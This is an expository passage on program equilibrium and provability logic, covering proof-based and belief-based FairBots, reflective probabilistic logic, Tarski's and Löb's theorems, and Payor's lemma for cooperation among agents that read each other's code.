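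Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays fixed throughout each simulation. Each of the other two then sees a defection in simulation with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If they respond to a simulated defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, an average of 13. The first pirate's overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. The best alternative punishment, in which the others defect, still leaves the first pirate with about 10.66.

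Better simulation methods can't remove this limit entirely. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve everything that programs comparing source code can. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach.

The problem disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, because the punishments then add up and the players don't have to act at the same moment. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game because a player gets 2 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. In these games, private randomness is enough to sustain any payoffs above the minimax level that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently.

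### When the program doesn't know whom it faces

All the programs discussed so far receive their opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over a fixed list of possible opponents. The uncertainty is about which program the opponent is, and proofs are still used to determine how each program behaves.

The version of FairBot_k for this setting is called TauDupocBot. For each program on the list with a positive probability, it searches for a proof of at most k characters that the program would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the programs for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution. Suppose these programs have a total probability of 0.7 and DefectBot has a probability of 0.3. TauDupocBot then cooperates if α = 0.5 and defects if α = 0.8.

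TauDupocBot can be exploited even if its proof system is sound. In the example with α = 0.5, the real opponent may be DefectBot, and TauDupocBot then gets nothing. Setting α to 1 doesn't rule this out if the distribution gives no weight to the real opponent.

Even if the real opponent is one of the programs that passed the test, it may still defect. The proof shows that it cooperates when it is certain that it is facing TauDupocBot, but in the actual match the opponent also receives only a distribution. Soundness protects FairBot_k because its proof is about the match it is playing, but it does not protect TauDupocBot in the same way because TauDupocBot's proof is about a different match.

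Cooperation also requires that the information players have about each other's code reveal something about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but gives the opponent the same distribution, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

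To find out how much information is enough, they gave eight programs signals of varying quality and calculated the equilibria. They measured quality as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for signals based on how similarly the programs behave:

| Caution α | Information needed |
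|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

Signals based on the similarity of the programs' code had a threshold of only 0.07 at α = 0.5, but also needed full information at α = 1. At or above each threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, and below it none did. These results are for programs that fail to find the proofs whose length is still an open question. If programs do find them, populations still reach full cooperation when the signals are informative enough, but there is no longer a single threshold.

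## Probabilities that describe themselves

TauDupocBot assigns probabilities to its opponent's possible identities, but it still uses proofs to determine how each possible opponent behaves. A program could instead assign a probability to the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me" and cooperate if that probability is high enough. If the opponent follows the same rule, the sentence is about probabilities, so the probability assignment must cover statements about its own values. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved that an assignment can describe itself with arbitrarily small error. But such an assignment is as compatible with mutual defection between two of these programs as with mutual cooperation.

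### Coherent probabilities for sentences

Let P assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language. P is coherent if it follows these rules:

- Tautologies have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The 2013 paper did not list the second rule. Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, found that without the rule they couldn't even show that "φ and ψ" is as probable as "ψ and φ".

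If P is coherent, we can choose a model of the language at random so that each sentence φ is true in it with probability P(φ). To do this, we go through all sentences in some order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence undecided, we add either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on those choices. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and it contains φ with probability P(φ).

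We also require P to assign probability 1 to the axioms of a background theory T, such as PA or set theory. P then assigns probability 1 to everything T proves and 0 to everything T refutes. P can assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that T leaves undecided, such as PA's consistency if T is PA.

Coherent probabilities are a strong idealisation because they already take every proof into account. If an ordinary program halts, PA proves which move it makes, so P gives each of its possible moves a probability of 0 or 1, even if the program would run for a trillion years. Levine wanted a program to have some confidence about unfamiliar code before finding a proof, which coherent probabilities don't provide.

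### Why a language cannot define its own truth

A theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936 constrains systems that reason about their own probabilities. Suppose a language had a formula True for which True('φ') ↔ φ held for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. By the Diagonal Lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to ¬True('G'), so True('G') would be equivalent to its own negation. So no consistent language that can express basic arithmetic contains such a formula. Provability avoids the contradiction because □φ ↔ φ does not hold for every φ.

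Logicians usually respond in one of two ways. They define truth for each language in a richer one, or they let sentences such as G be neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), in which the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result, objects to the second approach. Many ordinary statements about self-reference also end up without a truth value, and the language cannot express which ones.

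Christiano and colleagues replaced truth values with probabilities, but this alone does not avoid Tarski's argument. If the probability function P took only the values 0 and 1 and the language could describe it exactly, "φ has probability 1" would work like a truth predicate and lead to the same contradiction.

### The reflection principle and the liar

We add a symbol to the language that is meant to stand for P. P(φ), without quotation marks, is the actual number that P assigns to φ. P('φ') is the expression for that number inside the language. The reflection principle requires the following for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b:

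> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if P(φ) = 0.7, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. P need not give probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is exactly 0.7.

The principle also limits P's errors about itself. If P assigns positive probability to "P('φ') is at least a", then P(φ) is at least a, because otherwise P would assign probability 1 to "P('φ') is below a". The same holds for "at most".

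The liar sentence shows why the intervals must be open, meaning that they exclude their endpoints. Let p be a rational number above 0 and at most 1, and let L be a sentence for which T proves:

> L ↔ P('L') < p

There are three cases.

1. Suppose P(L) is below p. By reflection, P is certain that P('L') < p. This is equivalent to L, so P(L) = 1, which is not below p.
2. Suppose P(L) is above p. By reflection, P is certain that P('L') > p. This implies that L is false, so P(L) = 0, which is not above p.
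3. The only remaining value is P(L) = p.

If the principle also covered closed intervals, we could set both a and b to p. P would then assign probability 1 to the statement that P('L') is exactly p. That statement implies that L is false, so P(L) would be 0 instead of p. With open intervals, P assigns probability 1 only to the statements that P('L') is within a given positive distance of p.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about the result, uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". P assigns this statement a probability of exactly 0.3. It also assigns 0.3 to the claim that this probability is slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it is not.

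We can't reverse the reflection principle either. If p = 1, then P(L) = 1, so P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('L') is below 1. That statement is false, but P also assigns probability 1 to P('L') being above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, so the error is smaller than any positive rational number.

### Why a self-describing assignment exists

Christiano and colleagues proved that some coherent P satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once. The proof looks for an assignment that agrees with its own description:

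1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments on the extended language that give T's axioms probability 1. Each assignment is a point with one coordinate per sentence. A is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two assignments in A is also in A. It is also compact, a property that for ordinary shapes means being bounded and containing their own boundary.
2. For each P in A, list every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b that is true of P.
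3. Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of everything on this list. They describe P correctly, but their own values may be different.
4. f(P) is never empty. Any finite part of the list only requires finitely many values to lie in certain open intervals, and we can always choose rational numbers that do. By the compactness theorem of logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does, so the whole list has a model together with T.
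5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a P that belongs to f(P). This P is certain of its own list, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem also requires f to have a closed graph: if assignments Pₙ approach P, and members Qₙ of f(Pₙ) approach Q, then Q must belong to f(P). Open intervals guarantee this. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Each of the corresponding Qₙ therefore assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, and so Q does too. With closed intervals, Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside without ever entering the interval.

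The proof assumes that T is consistent and that its axioms don't mention the new symbol. Axioms that mentioned it could restrict the values we choose in step 4. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out that the second assumption limits T. If T is set theory, for example, its axioms don't let us define a set by a condition that contains the symbol.

Another reader found that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the new symbol. An assignment with only the values 0 and 1 would trivially satisfy that version. The proof already covered all sentences, so only the statement needed correcting. The full theorem excludes such assignments because a liar sentence with p = 0.5 must have probability 0.5.

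Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no procedure for finding one. It also doesn't imply that there is only one.

### FairBot with belief in place of proof

Consider a program that cooperates if P gives "my opponent cooperates with me" a probability above a belief threshold p, where p is between 0 and 1. This is FairBot with belief in place of proof. The program would have to look up P's values, which we assume it can do. Let C be the sentence "this program cooperates with its copy". From the source code, T proves:

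> C ↔ P('C') > p

The blog post *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* shows that, for sentences of this kind, reflection leaves only three possible values of P(C). If P(C) is above p, then P assigns probability 1 to P('C') > p, so P(C) = 1. If P(C) is below p, then P assigns probability 1 to P('C') < p, so P(C) = 0. The third possible value is p.

We can compare C with the liar by asking which values the assignments in f(P) may have:

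| Value that P gives the sentence | Values in f(P) for the liar L | Values in f(P) for C |
|---|---|---|
| below p | 1 | 0 |
| exactly p | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above p | 0 | 1 |

A self-describing assignment must have the same value before and after. This happens only at p for L, and at 0, p and 1 for C.

All three values can occur in an assignment that also covers every other sentence, which the blog post leaves open. A small change to the fixed-point proof shows this. To get P(C) = 1, we replace A with the set of assignments in A that give C probability 1. This set is still convex and compact. For each P in it, the list of true statements about P includes one that puts P('C') above p. That statement implies C, so every assignment in f(P) also gives C probability 1. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a self-describing assignment with P(C) = 1. The same argument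 gives one with P(C) = 0.

When P(C) = p, the list only requires P('C') to be within every positive rational distance of p. In some models of the list, P('C') is slightly above p, so C is true. In others, P('C') is not above p, so C is false. Giving the models where C is true a total weight of p yields an assignment in f(P) that gives C probability p, and Kakutani's theorem applies again.

Two copies of the program cooperate if P(C) = 1 and defect if P(C) = 0. If P(C) = p, they also defect, because the rule requires P(C) to be above p. With a belief threshold of p = 0.9, P would then assign 90% probability to cooperation that doesn't happen. Changing the rule to "at least p" leaves the same three possible values of P(C), but the copies would cooperate when P(C) = p.

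The original FairBots avoid mutual defection because PA can prove that a proof exists but can't prove that no proof exists. Reflection removes this asymmetry. Whether P(C) is above or below the threshold, P assigns probability 1 to that fact. If P(C) = 0, P therefore assigns probability 1 to both copies defecting, so defection is self-fulfilling too.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered players who choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to P. Their actions always form a Nash equilibrium. The commenter believed that every Nash equilibrium also results from some P that satisfies reflection, but had not worked through the proof. If the commenter was right, reflection would not determine which equilibrium the players reach in these games either. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such players would defect because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

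### An opponent that exploits high confidence

The original FairBot is unexploitable because a sound system proves only true sentences. A FairBot that uses belief instead of proof loses this guarantee if its opponent can also look up P. We can turn the liar sentence into an opponent, LiarBot, that cooperates if and only if P gives "LiarBot cooperates" a probability below q.

Suppose the belief threshold is 0.9 and q is 0.95. The liar argument gives "LiarBot cooperates" a probability of exactly 0.95. This is above 0.9, so the belief-based FairBot cooperates. But 0.95 is not below q, so LiarBot defects and earns 3 points while its opponent gets nothing.

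A higher threshold doesn't prevent this. Even when q is 1, P gives probability 1 to LiarBot cooperating, yet LiarBot defects and exploits its opponent. LiarBot must compare P's value with q exactly, which a program that could only approximate P couldn't do. The belief-based FairBot is safe against a halting program that doesn't use P, because P gives probability 1 to whatever that program does.

### Löb's theorem fails for threshold belief

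Replacing provability with belief above p turns Löb's theorem into the claim that if T proves P('φ') > p → φ, then T proves φ. C is a counterexample. T proves P('C') > p → C, because this is one half of C's definition. But T does not prove C, because if it did, every assignment we consider would give C probability 1, and some give it 0.

The theorem is still false if φ only has to be believed under P, because the assignments with P(C) = 0 are counterexamples to that version too. Reflection alone therefore can't guarantee that the two copies cooperate.

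The difference from provability is even clearer for a false sentence of arithmetic. PA can't prove "if 2+2=3 is provable, then 2+2=3", but P assigns probability 1 to "if 2+2=3 has a probability above p, then 2+2=3". Since P(2+2=3) is 0, reflection implies that P assigns probability 1 to the condition being false.

*Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* looks for the step at which Löb's proof breaks down. Each of the three rules for the box has a counterpart:

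- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- **Distribution.** If "φ implies ψ" has a probability above 1−ε and φ has a probability above 1−δ, then ψ has a probability above 1−ε−δ.
- **Inner necessitation.** If P(φ) > p, then P is certain that P('φ') > p.

Each use of the distribution rule can lower the guaranteed probability. If "φ implies ψ" and φ each have a probability just over 0.95, the rule guarantees only about 0.90 for ψ, so an agent with a belief threshold of 0.95 may believe both premises but not the conclusion.

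The blog post uses a self-referring sentence about certainty to try to avoid this loss. For any sentence φ, let S be equivalent to "if P('S') > 0, then P('φ') = 1".

1. Suppose P(S) > 0. By reflection, P is certain that P('S') > 0.
2. P therefore gives positive probability to S and P('S') > 0 holding together. These imply P('φ') = 1, so this also has positive probability.
3. If P gives positive probability to "P('φ') is at least 1", then P(φ) really is at least 1. So P(φ) = 1.
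4. We have shown that if P(S) > 0, then P(φ) = 1. This is exactly what S states about P.

In Löb's proof, the corresponding step is a theorem of PA, so PA proves S and necessitation gives □S. Here the argument is made outside T and uses reflection, which T does not prove, so necessitation doesn't apply. Reflection doesn't help either, because S states that P('S') is exactly 0 or P('φ') is exactly 1, and P need not assign probability 1 to true statements about its exact values. If P(φ) is below 1, then P(S) must be 0, even though what S states about P is true.

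*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, describes this failure as both good and bad news. An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its own beliefs in ways that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs, but the usual argument for cooperation no longer works. The post proposes to recover the argument with a different result, Payor's lemma.

### Introspection principles that lead to contradictions

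The reflection principle is a fact about P that we state from outside. A system's axioms might also include principles about its own probabilities. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study which such principles are consistent in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*. Probability is type-free if it applies to sentences that mention probability.

The basic system, RKf, combines a theory of the rational numbers with the usual rules for probabilities, written Pr. It also has a form of necessitation: if RKf proves φ, then it proves Pr(φ) = 1. This rule applies to sentences about Pr and to any axioms we add.

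One natural addition is Pr4, which states that if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that adding it produces a contradiction. Their argument uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1":

1. RKf proves that if Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false. By necessitation, this implication has probability 1.
2. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By Pr4, "Pr(λ) = 1" also has probability 1. By step 1, so does ¬λ.
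3. A sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1. So λ does not have probability 1.
4. This is what λ states, so the system has proved λ. By necessitation, Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 3.

Löb's theorem gives the same result more directly. Pr4 is inner necessitation with certainty in place of provability, and RKf already has the other two rules, so adding Pr4 would make Löb's theorem hold for certainty. RKf proves that a contradiction has probability 0, so it also proves "if a contradiction has probability 1, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove the contradiction. PA has all three rules too, but it can't prove that contradictions are unprovable.

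Several other principles also can't be added consistently as axioms. One is that if Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) < 1) = 1. This is a special case of the reflection principle, which the 2013 assignments satisfy. They avoid contradiction because the principle isn't an axiom of T, so necessitation doesn't make P certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues likewise note that RKf could have a model in which every instance of Pr4 is true, as long as Pr4 is not an axiom.

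They also reject a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial: given that your probability for φ is a, φ should have probability a. The sentence λ is a counterexample. If Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false, so the probability of λ given "Pr(λ) = 1" is 0. The principle can then hold only if "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 0. But "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to ¬λ, so ¬λ would also have probability 0 and λ would have probability 1. Necessitation would then give "Pr(λ) = 1" probability 1, which contradicts the 0 that the principle requires.

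The converse of Pr4, which says that if Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1, is consistent with RKf. Alongside RKf, a system can therefore have an axiom that makes it certain of φ whenever it is certain that it is certain of φ, but it can't have Pr4, which would make it certain that it is certain of φ whenever it is certain of φ.

### A reflective assignment cannot trust its own reflection

Interest in reflective probabilities came partly from a problem about AI systems that modify themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) considers an agent that wants to build a successor that uses the same proof system. To approve the successor, the agent has to trust whatever the successor proves, but by Löb's theorem a consistent system can't prove that all its own proofs lead to true conclusions. The paper left open the same problem for agents that reason with probabilities.

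The 2013 assignments allow only part of this self-trust. P satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* strengthens this result. No coherent P that satisfies reflection can assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a reflection principle stated inside the language.

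If the inner principle is the reflection principle with P(φ) replaced by P('φ'), the liar sentence with p = 1 is enough to show this. Let K be the claim that P is coherent, assigns probability 1 to T's theorems, and satisfies the inner principle.

1. L states that P('L') < 1, and we know that P(L) = 1.
2. Suppose that K and L are both true. By the inner principle, "P('L') < 1" has probability 1.
3. This sentence is equivalent to L, so L has probability 1 as well. But then L is false.
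4. T can carry out this argument, so it proves that K and L are not both true. Since P(L) = 1, P(K) must be 0.

The researchers had hoped to start with an assignment that gives its own reflection principle some small probability and then condition on the principle repeatedly to obtain stronger assignments. This can't work, because conditioning on a claim requires it to have positive probability.

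According to the forum post, P can be certain of its own coherence while satisfying either the outer principle or the inner one. The post doesn't include a proof of either result. Commenters also considered a version of the inner principle that allows a fixed error. Christiano seemed to have an argument that this version fails if the error is small enough, but nobody in the discussion had checked it carefully.

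### Why no program can compute these probabilities

The fixed-point proof gives no algorithm for computing the probabilities, and no other proof could. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment is coherent and also gives every theorem of PA probability 1. An assignment is computable if a program can calculate each probability to any desired accuracy.

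If such a program existed, we could go through all sentences of arithmetic and add either each sentence or its negation to a list, so that the sentences on the list always have a positive probability of all being true together. At least one of the two choices always works, and we would eventually find one by calculating the probabilities more and more accurately. This would produce a computable list that is consistent with PA and decides every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

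The argument doesn't use reflection, but it applies to every reflective P whose background theory includes PA. The belief-based FairBot is therefore as idealised as the original FairBot, which has unlimited proof search.

Mercier and colleagues find coherent assignments that a program can compute in the limit. The program keeps revising its estimate for each sentence, and the estimates converge to the assigned probability. The program cannot determine how close its current estimate is, so Mercier and colleagues consider these assignments unsatisfactory for practical reasoning. Their construction also does not require an assignment to describe itself.

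Gaifman's condition, a common assumption, makes the problem much worse. It requires the probability of "some number has property X" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property X" as n grows. Together with certainty about PA, this forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, such an assignment can't be defined in arithmetic, so no program can compute it even in the limit.

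The reflective assignments of 2013 violate Gaifman's condition. P gives probability p to the liar sentence L, defined as P('L') < p. If P('L') is below p, then it is below p − 1/n for some positive whole number n, so the claim that such an n exists has probability at least p. But P(L) is exactly p, so by reflection P gives probability 1 to the claim that P('L') is above p − 1/n, for each particular n. P therefore gives probability 0 to the claim that any given finite list contains such an n.

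Cieśliński and colleagues found a similar conflict when they added a version of Gaifman's condition to their axioms. The resulting system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each particular number, that this number doesn't. They conclude that the system is unsuitable as a theory of type-free probability. RKf, which lacks the condition, has an interpretation in the ordinary numbers and proves no new theorems about mathematics.

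## Payor's lemma and cooperation at a belief threshold

Two FairBots that act on belief instead of proof may defect against each other, because Löb's theorem fails for belief above a threshold. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) gives another route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. The lemma's proof uses fewer rules than the proof of Löb's theorem and carries over to probabilities almost unchanged. FairBot's protection against defectors is harder to preserve when proof is replaced by belief.

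### A proof in six lines

Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch's follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), interprets □x → x as a claim that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's premise is then that the group cooperates once it verifies that it is trustworthy.

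| Line | Sentence | Reason | Meaning for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology | If it cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | **necessitation** and **distribution** from line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | premise | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy. |
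| 5 | □(□x → x) | **necessitation** from line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

The proof uses necessitation twice and distribution once. Unlike Löb's proof, it doesn't use inner necessitation or need the Diagonal Lemma to construct a self-referring sentence.

In PA, anything provable with Payor's lemma is also provable with Löb's theorem. Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, which would give x immediately. Conversely, PA proves the formalized Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) → □x, so Payor's premise follows from □x → x. The two premises are therefore equivalent in PA, but showing this takes Löb's theorem. The lemma is useful where Löb's theorem isn't available.

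### Critch's theorem for groups

Let A, B and C be the sentences that three agents cooperate, and let E be "A and B and C". Each agent may have its own proof system, as long as it extends PA. Write □_A φ for "A's system proves φ", and □_G φ for "all three systems prove φ". Critch assumes that PA proves the following about A, and the same about B and C with their own systems:

> □_A(□_G E → E) → A

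So A cooperates if its system proves that a proof of E accepted by everyone would make E true, which is written □_G E → E. If all three systems prove this, then all three agents cooperate, which makes E true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □_G(□_G E → E) → E, which is Payor's premise with □_G as the box. Necessitation and distribution hold for □_G because they hold for each of the three systems, so PA proves E by Payor's lemma.

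The argument works for any number of agents. It takes about 6 lines of logic by Critch's count, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. Critch also describes agents that reason about one another separately, but the proof for them is longer because A has to consider what B thinks about C, and so on.

A commenter on Demski's post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) compares the rule to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay if enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

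The assumptions specify only when an agent must cooperate. CooperateBot satisfies them too, so an agent can meet them and still be exploited. To avoid exploitation, an agent must also defect when it finds no proof. The resulting "group rule" is to cooperate if and only if there is a proof that "if E is provable, then E".

### The same behavior as FairBot

For two players there is a similar rule that mentions each player separately. Let A be "this program cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates". The pair rule is:

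> A ↔ □(□A → B)

The program's decision depends on what its opponent would do given a proof that the program cooperates. FairBot's rule is A ↔ □B. CIMCIC's rule is A ↔ □(A → B), which assumes the program's cooperation rather than a proof of it.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes the pair rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays you if there is a proof that you cooperate and the player defects anyway. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. Two fair players, even with different source code, then reason as follows:

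1. Suppose there is a proof that A's player cooperates. This also proves that A's player doesn't betray B's player, because betrayal requires defection.
2. B's player is fair, so it cooperates. B's player therefore never betrays A's player.
3. A's player can prove this from B's source code, so it cooperates.
4. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that B's player cooperates.

Like Payor's proof, this one uses only necessitation and distribution. Two CIMCICs with different code also cooperate, but the natural proof needs inner necessitation to get from "A cooperates" to "there is a proof that A cooperates".

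Comments on Critch's post show that any program with the pair rule also obeys FairBot's rule:

- If PA proves B, it also proves the weaker sentence □A → B, so A cooperates. This gives □B → A.
- If A cooperates, PA has a proof of □A → B. By inner necessitation, PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves A. It can verify that proof as well, so it proves □A. Combining □A with □A → B, it proves B. This gives A → □B.

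Deriving the pair rule from FairBot's rule requires Löb's theorem, and *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) explains how to do it. Substituting □B for A turns the pair rule into □B ↔ □(□□B → B), which is a theorem of Gödel–Löb logic (the three rules plus Löb's theorem). In that logic, a self-referring definition of this kind has only one solution, so the two rules define the same behavior. For two players, the group rule is also equivalent to them.

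In PA, then, the new definition doesn't change how FairBot plays. It still cooperates with CooperateBot, and it is still unexploitable if PA is sound. But the proof that it's unexploitable uses A → □B and so needs inner necessitation, which the proof of cooperation avoids.

Against DefectBot, B is false, so □A → B amounts to "there is no proof that I cooperate". PA can't prove this, because it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable. If it could, the program would cooperate and get nothing, and one commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* asked whether an agent that cooperates in such a case is self-destructive.

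Some unexploitable programs that cooperate with their copies differ from FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives one example, a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program. To cooperate, PrudentBot would have to prove in PA+1 that the program defects against DefectBot. This amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't do.

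### Cooperation in possible worlds

A Kripke frame is a set of possible worlds with arrows from each world to the worlds it can see. □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world it sees. Necessitation and distribution hold in every frame. Inner necessitation holds if, whenever one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third. Löb's theorem also requires that no path of arrows continues forever.

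*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) uses these frames to prove that two players with the pair rule cooperate. Both rules hold at every world.

1. Suppose A defects at some world. By its rule, □A → B isn't provable there, so this world sees a second world where □A is true and B defects.
2. B defects at the second world, so that world sees a third where □B is true and A defects.
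3. But □A is true at the second world, so A cooperates at the third. This is a contradiction.

The post interprets the second world as A's simulation of its opponent and the third as the simulated opponent's simulation of A. The chain of simulations stops there because A's simulation already assumes a proof that A cooperates. A related post, *How to read tableaux* (2026), compares the worlds to thought bubbles.

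The same method doesn't rule out defection under FairBot's original rule. If A defects, its world sees one where B defects, which sees one where A defects, and so on without ever reaching a contradiction. Even a single world that sees only itself can satisfy both players' rules with both defecting. Löb's theorem is needed to exclude such a world. The pair rule excludes it directly because neither player's cooperation is provable there, so □A → B is true and A would have to cooperate.

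Under the pair rule, mutual suspicion contradicts the players' own definitions, whereas under FairBot's rule it is consistent until Löb's theorem excludes it. In the post, the contradiction for the pair rule comes two steps from the starting world, while the corresponding argument for FairBot, with Löb's self-referring sentence added by hand, takes four.

### What a length-bounded version would cost

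Critch conjectured a bounded version of the lemma in a comment, with one short limit and one long one, but hadn't calculated the lengths. Suppose the premise is □_m(□_j x → x) → x, where j limits the proof of x and m limits the proof that the group is trustworthy. We can follow the six lines to see what they require:

- At line 2, a proof of x with j characters becomes a proof of □_j x → x with j + a characters, where a covers the tautology in line 1. The premise applies only if m is at least j + a.
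- At line 5, the proof of line 4 must fit within m characters. Its length depends on j and m only through the digits needed to write them.

The proof never has to verify a proof of j or m characters, so cooperation doesn't require j and m to outgrow the proof expansion function E. The proof also doesn't need a family of sentences p(k).

Protecting against defectors is harder. Suppose a member of the group is DefectBot, so S quickly refutes E. Then □_j E → E amounts to "E has no proof of at most j characters". S can prove this from the bounded consistency statement Con(n), for an n slightly above j. By Pudlák's upper bound, Con(n) has a proof of polynomial length. If m is large enough to allow a proof of that length, an agent with the group rule finds the proof and cooperates with DefectBot. If m is only j + a, the outcome depends on whether Con(n), for n near j, has a proof of about j characters,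 which is the same open question that affects PrudentBot_k.

Another commenter on Critch's post suggests a program that tries longer and longer proofs. In this pseudocode, F(i) is the length limit inside the sentence:

```
def PairBot_k(opponent):
    for i from 1 to k:
        if a proof of at most i characters shows that
           "if my cooperation has a proof of at most F(i)
            characters, my opponent cooperates":
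            return C
    return D
```

The commenter sets F(i) to i + C for a constant C, assuming that proving the program's own cooperation takes only C more steps. A proof of that cooperation is about E(i) characters long, because S has to verify the proof that the program found. We can therefore set F(i) to E(i) plus a constant.

With this choice, the program is unexploitable if S is sound. Whenever it cooperates, its cooperation has a proof of at most F(i) characters, so the sentence it proved implies that its opponent cooperates.

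Two such programs also cooperate when their budgets are large enough. Suppose A's cooperation has a proof of at most F(i) characters. Adding a line or two gives a proof of the sentence B searches for, and B finds it if its budget is slightly above F(i). This implication has a short proof in S, and A finds that proof if it is at most i characters long.

Suppose, for illustration, that the implication has a proof of 2,000 characters. If E(n) = 10n, both programs need budgets a little above 20,000 characters. If E(n) = n^16, they need more than 10^52. Inefficient verification therefore still makes the required budgets impractically large, but now the reason is that the program must be unexploitable. With the commenter's F(i) = i + C, the programs would cooperate at much smaller budgets, but the proof that nobody can exploit them would fail.

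### From proof to belief

Proof-based cooperation is sensitive to the exact formal system each program uses. Demski points out that someone confident in both PA and PA+1 shouldn't care much which of them a program uses, yet the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate, as it does with PrudentBot. An agent that acted on probabilities might be less sensitive to this choice.

Bel φ means that P('φ') > p, where p is the belief threshold. Distribution, the inference from Bel(a → b) and Bel a to Bel b, can fail because b can be less probable than both a and "a implies b". For example, suppose that there are ten equally likely cases, with a true in cases 1 to 9 and b true in cases 1 to 8. "a implies b" is false only in case 9, so it and a each have probability 0.9, but b has probability 0.8.

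In general, the two premises guarantee only that

> P(b) ≥ P(a → b) + P(a) − 1

Löb's proof uses distribution twice, so it can lose probability twice. If b has probability 0.8 and another implication has probability 0.9, combining them guarantees only that the next conclusion has probability at least 0.7.

Payor's proof uses distribution only at line 2, where the implication is x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, so it has probability 1, the bound becomes 1 + P(x) − 1 = P(x), and no probability is lost. The step requires only that a logically weaker sentence be at least as probable as a stronger one.

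Demski published this observation in 2023 in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*. The proof makes the following assumptions about a theory T that can mention P and do basic reasoning about rational numbers:

- **Certainty of theorems.** If T proves a, then T proves P('a') = 1.
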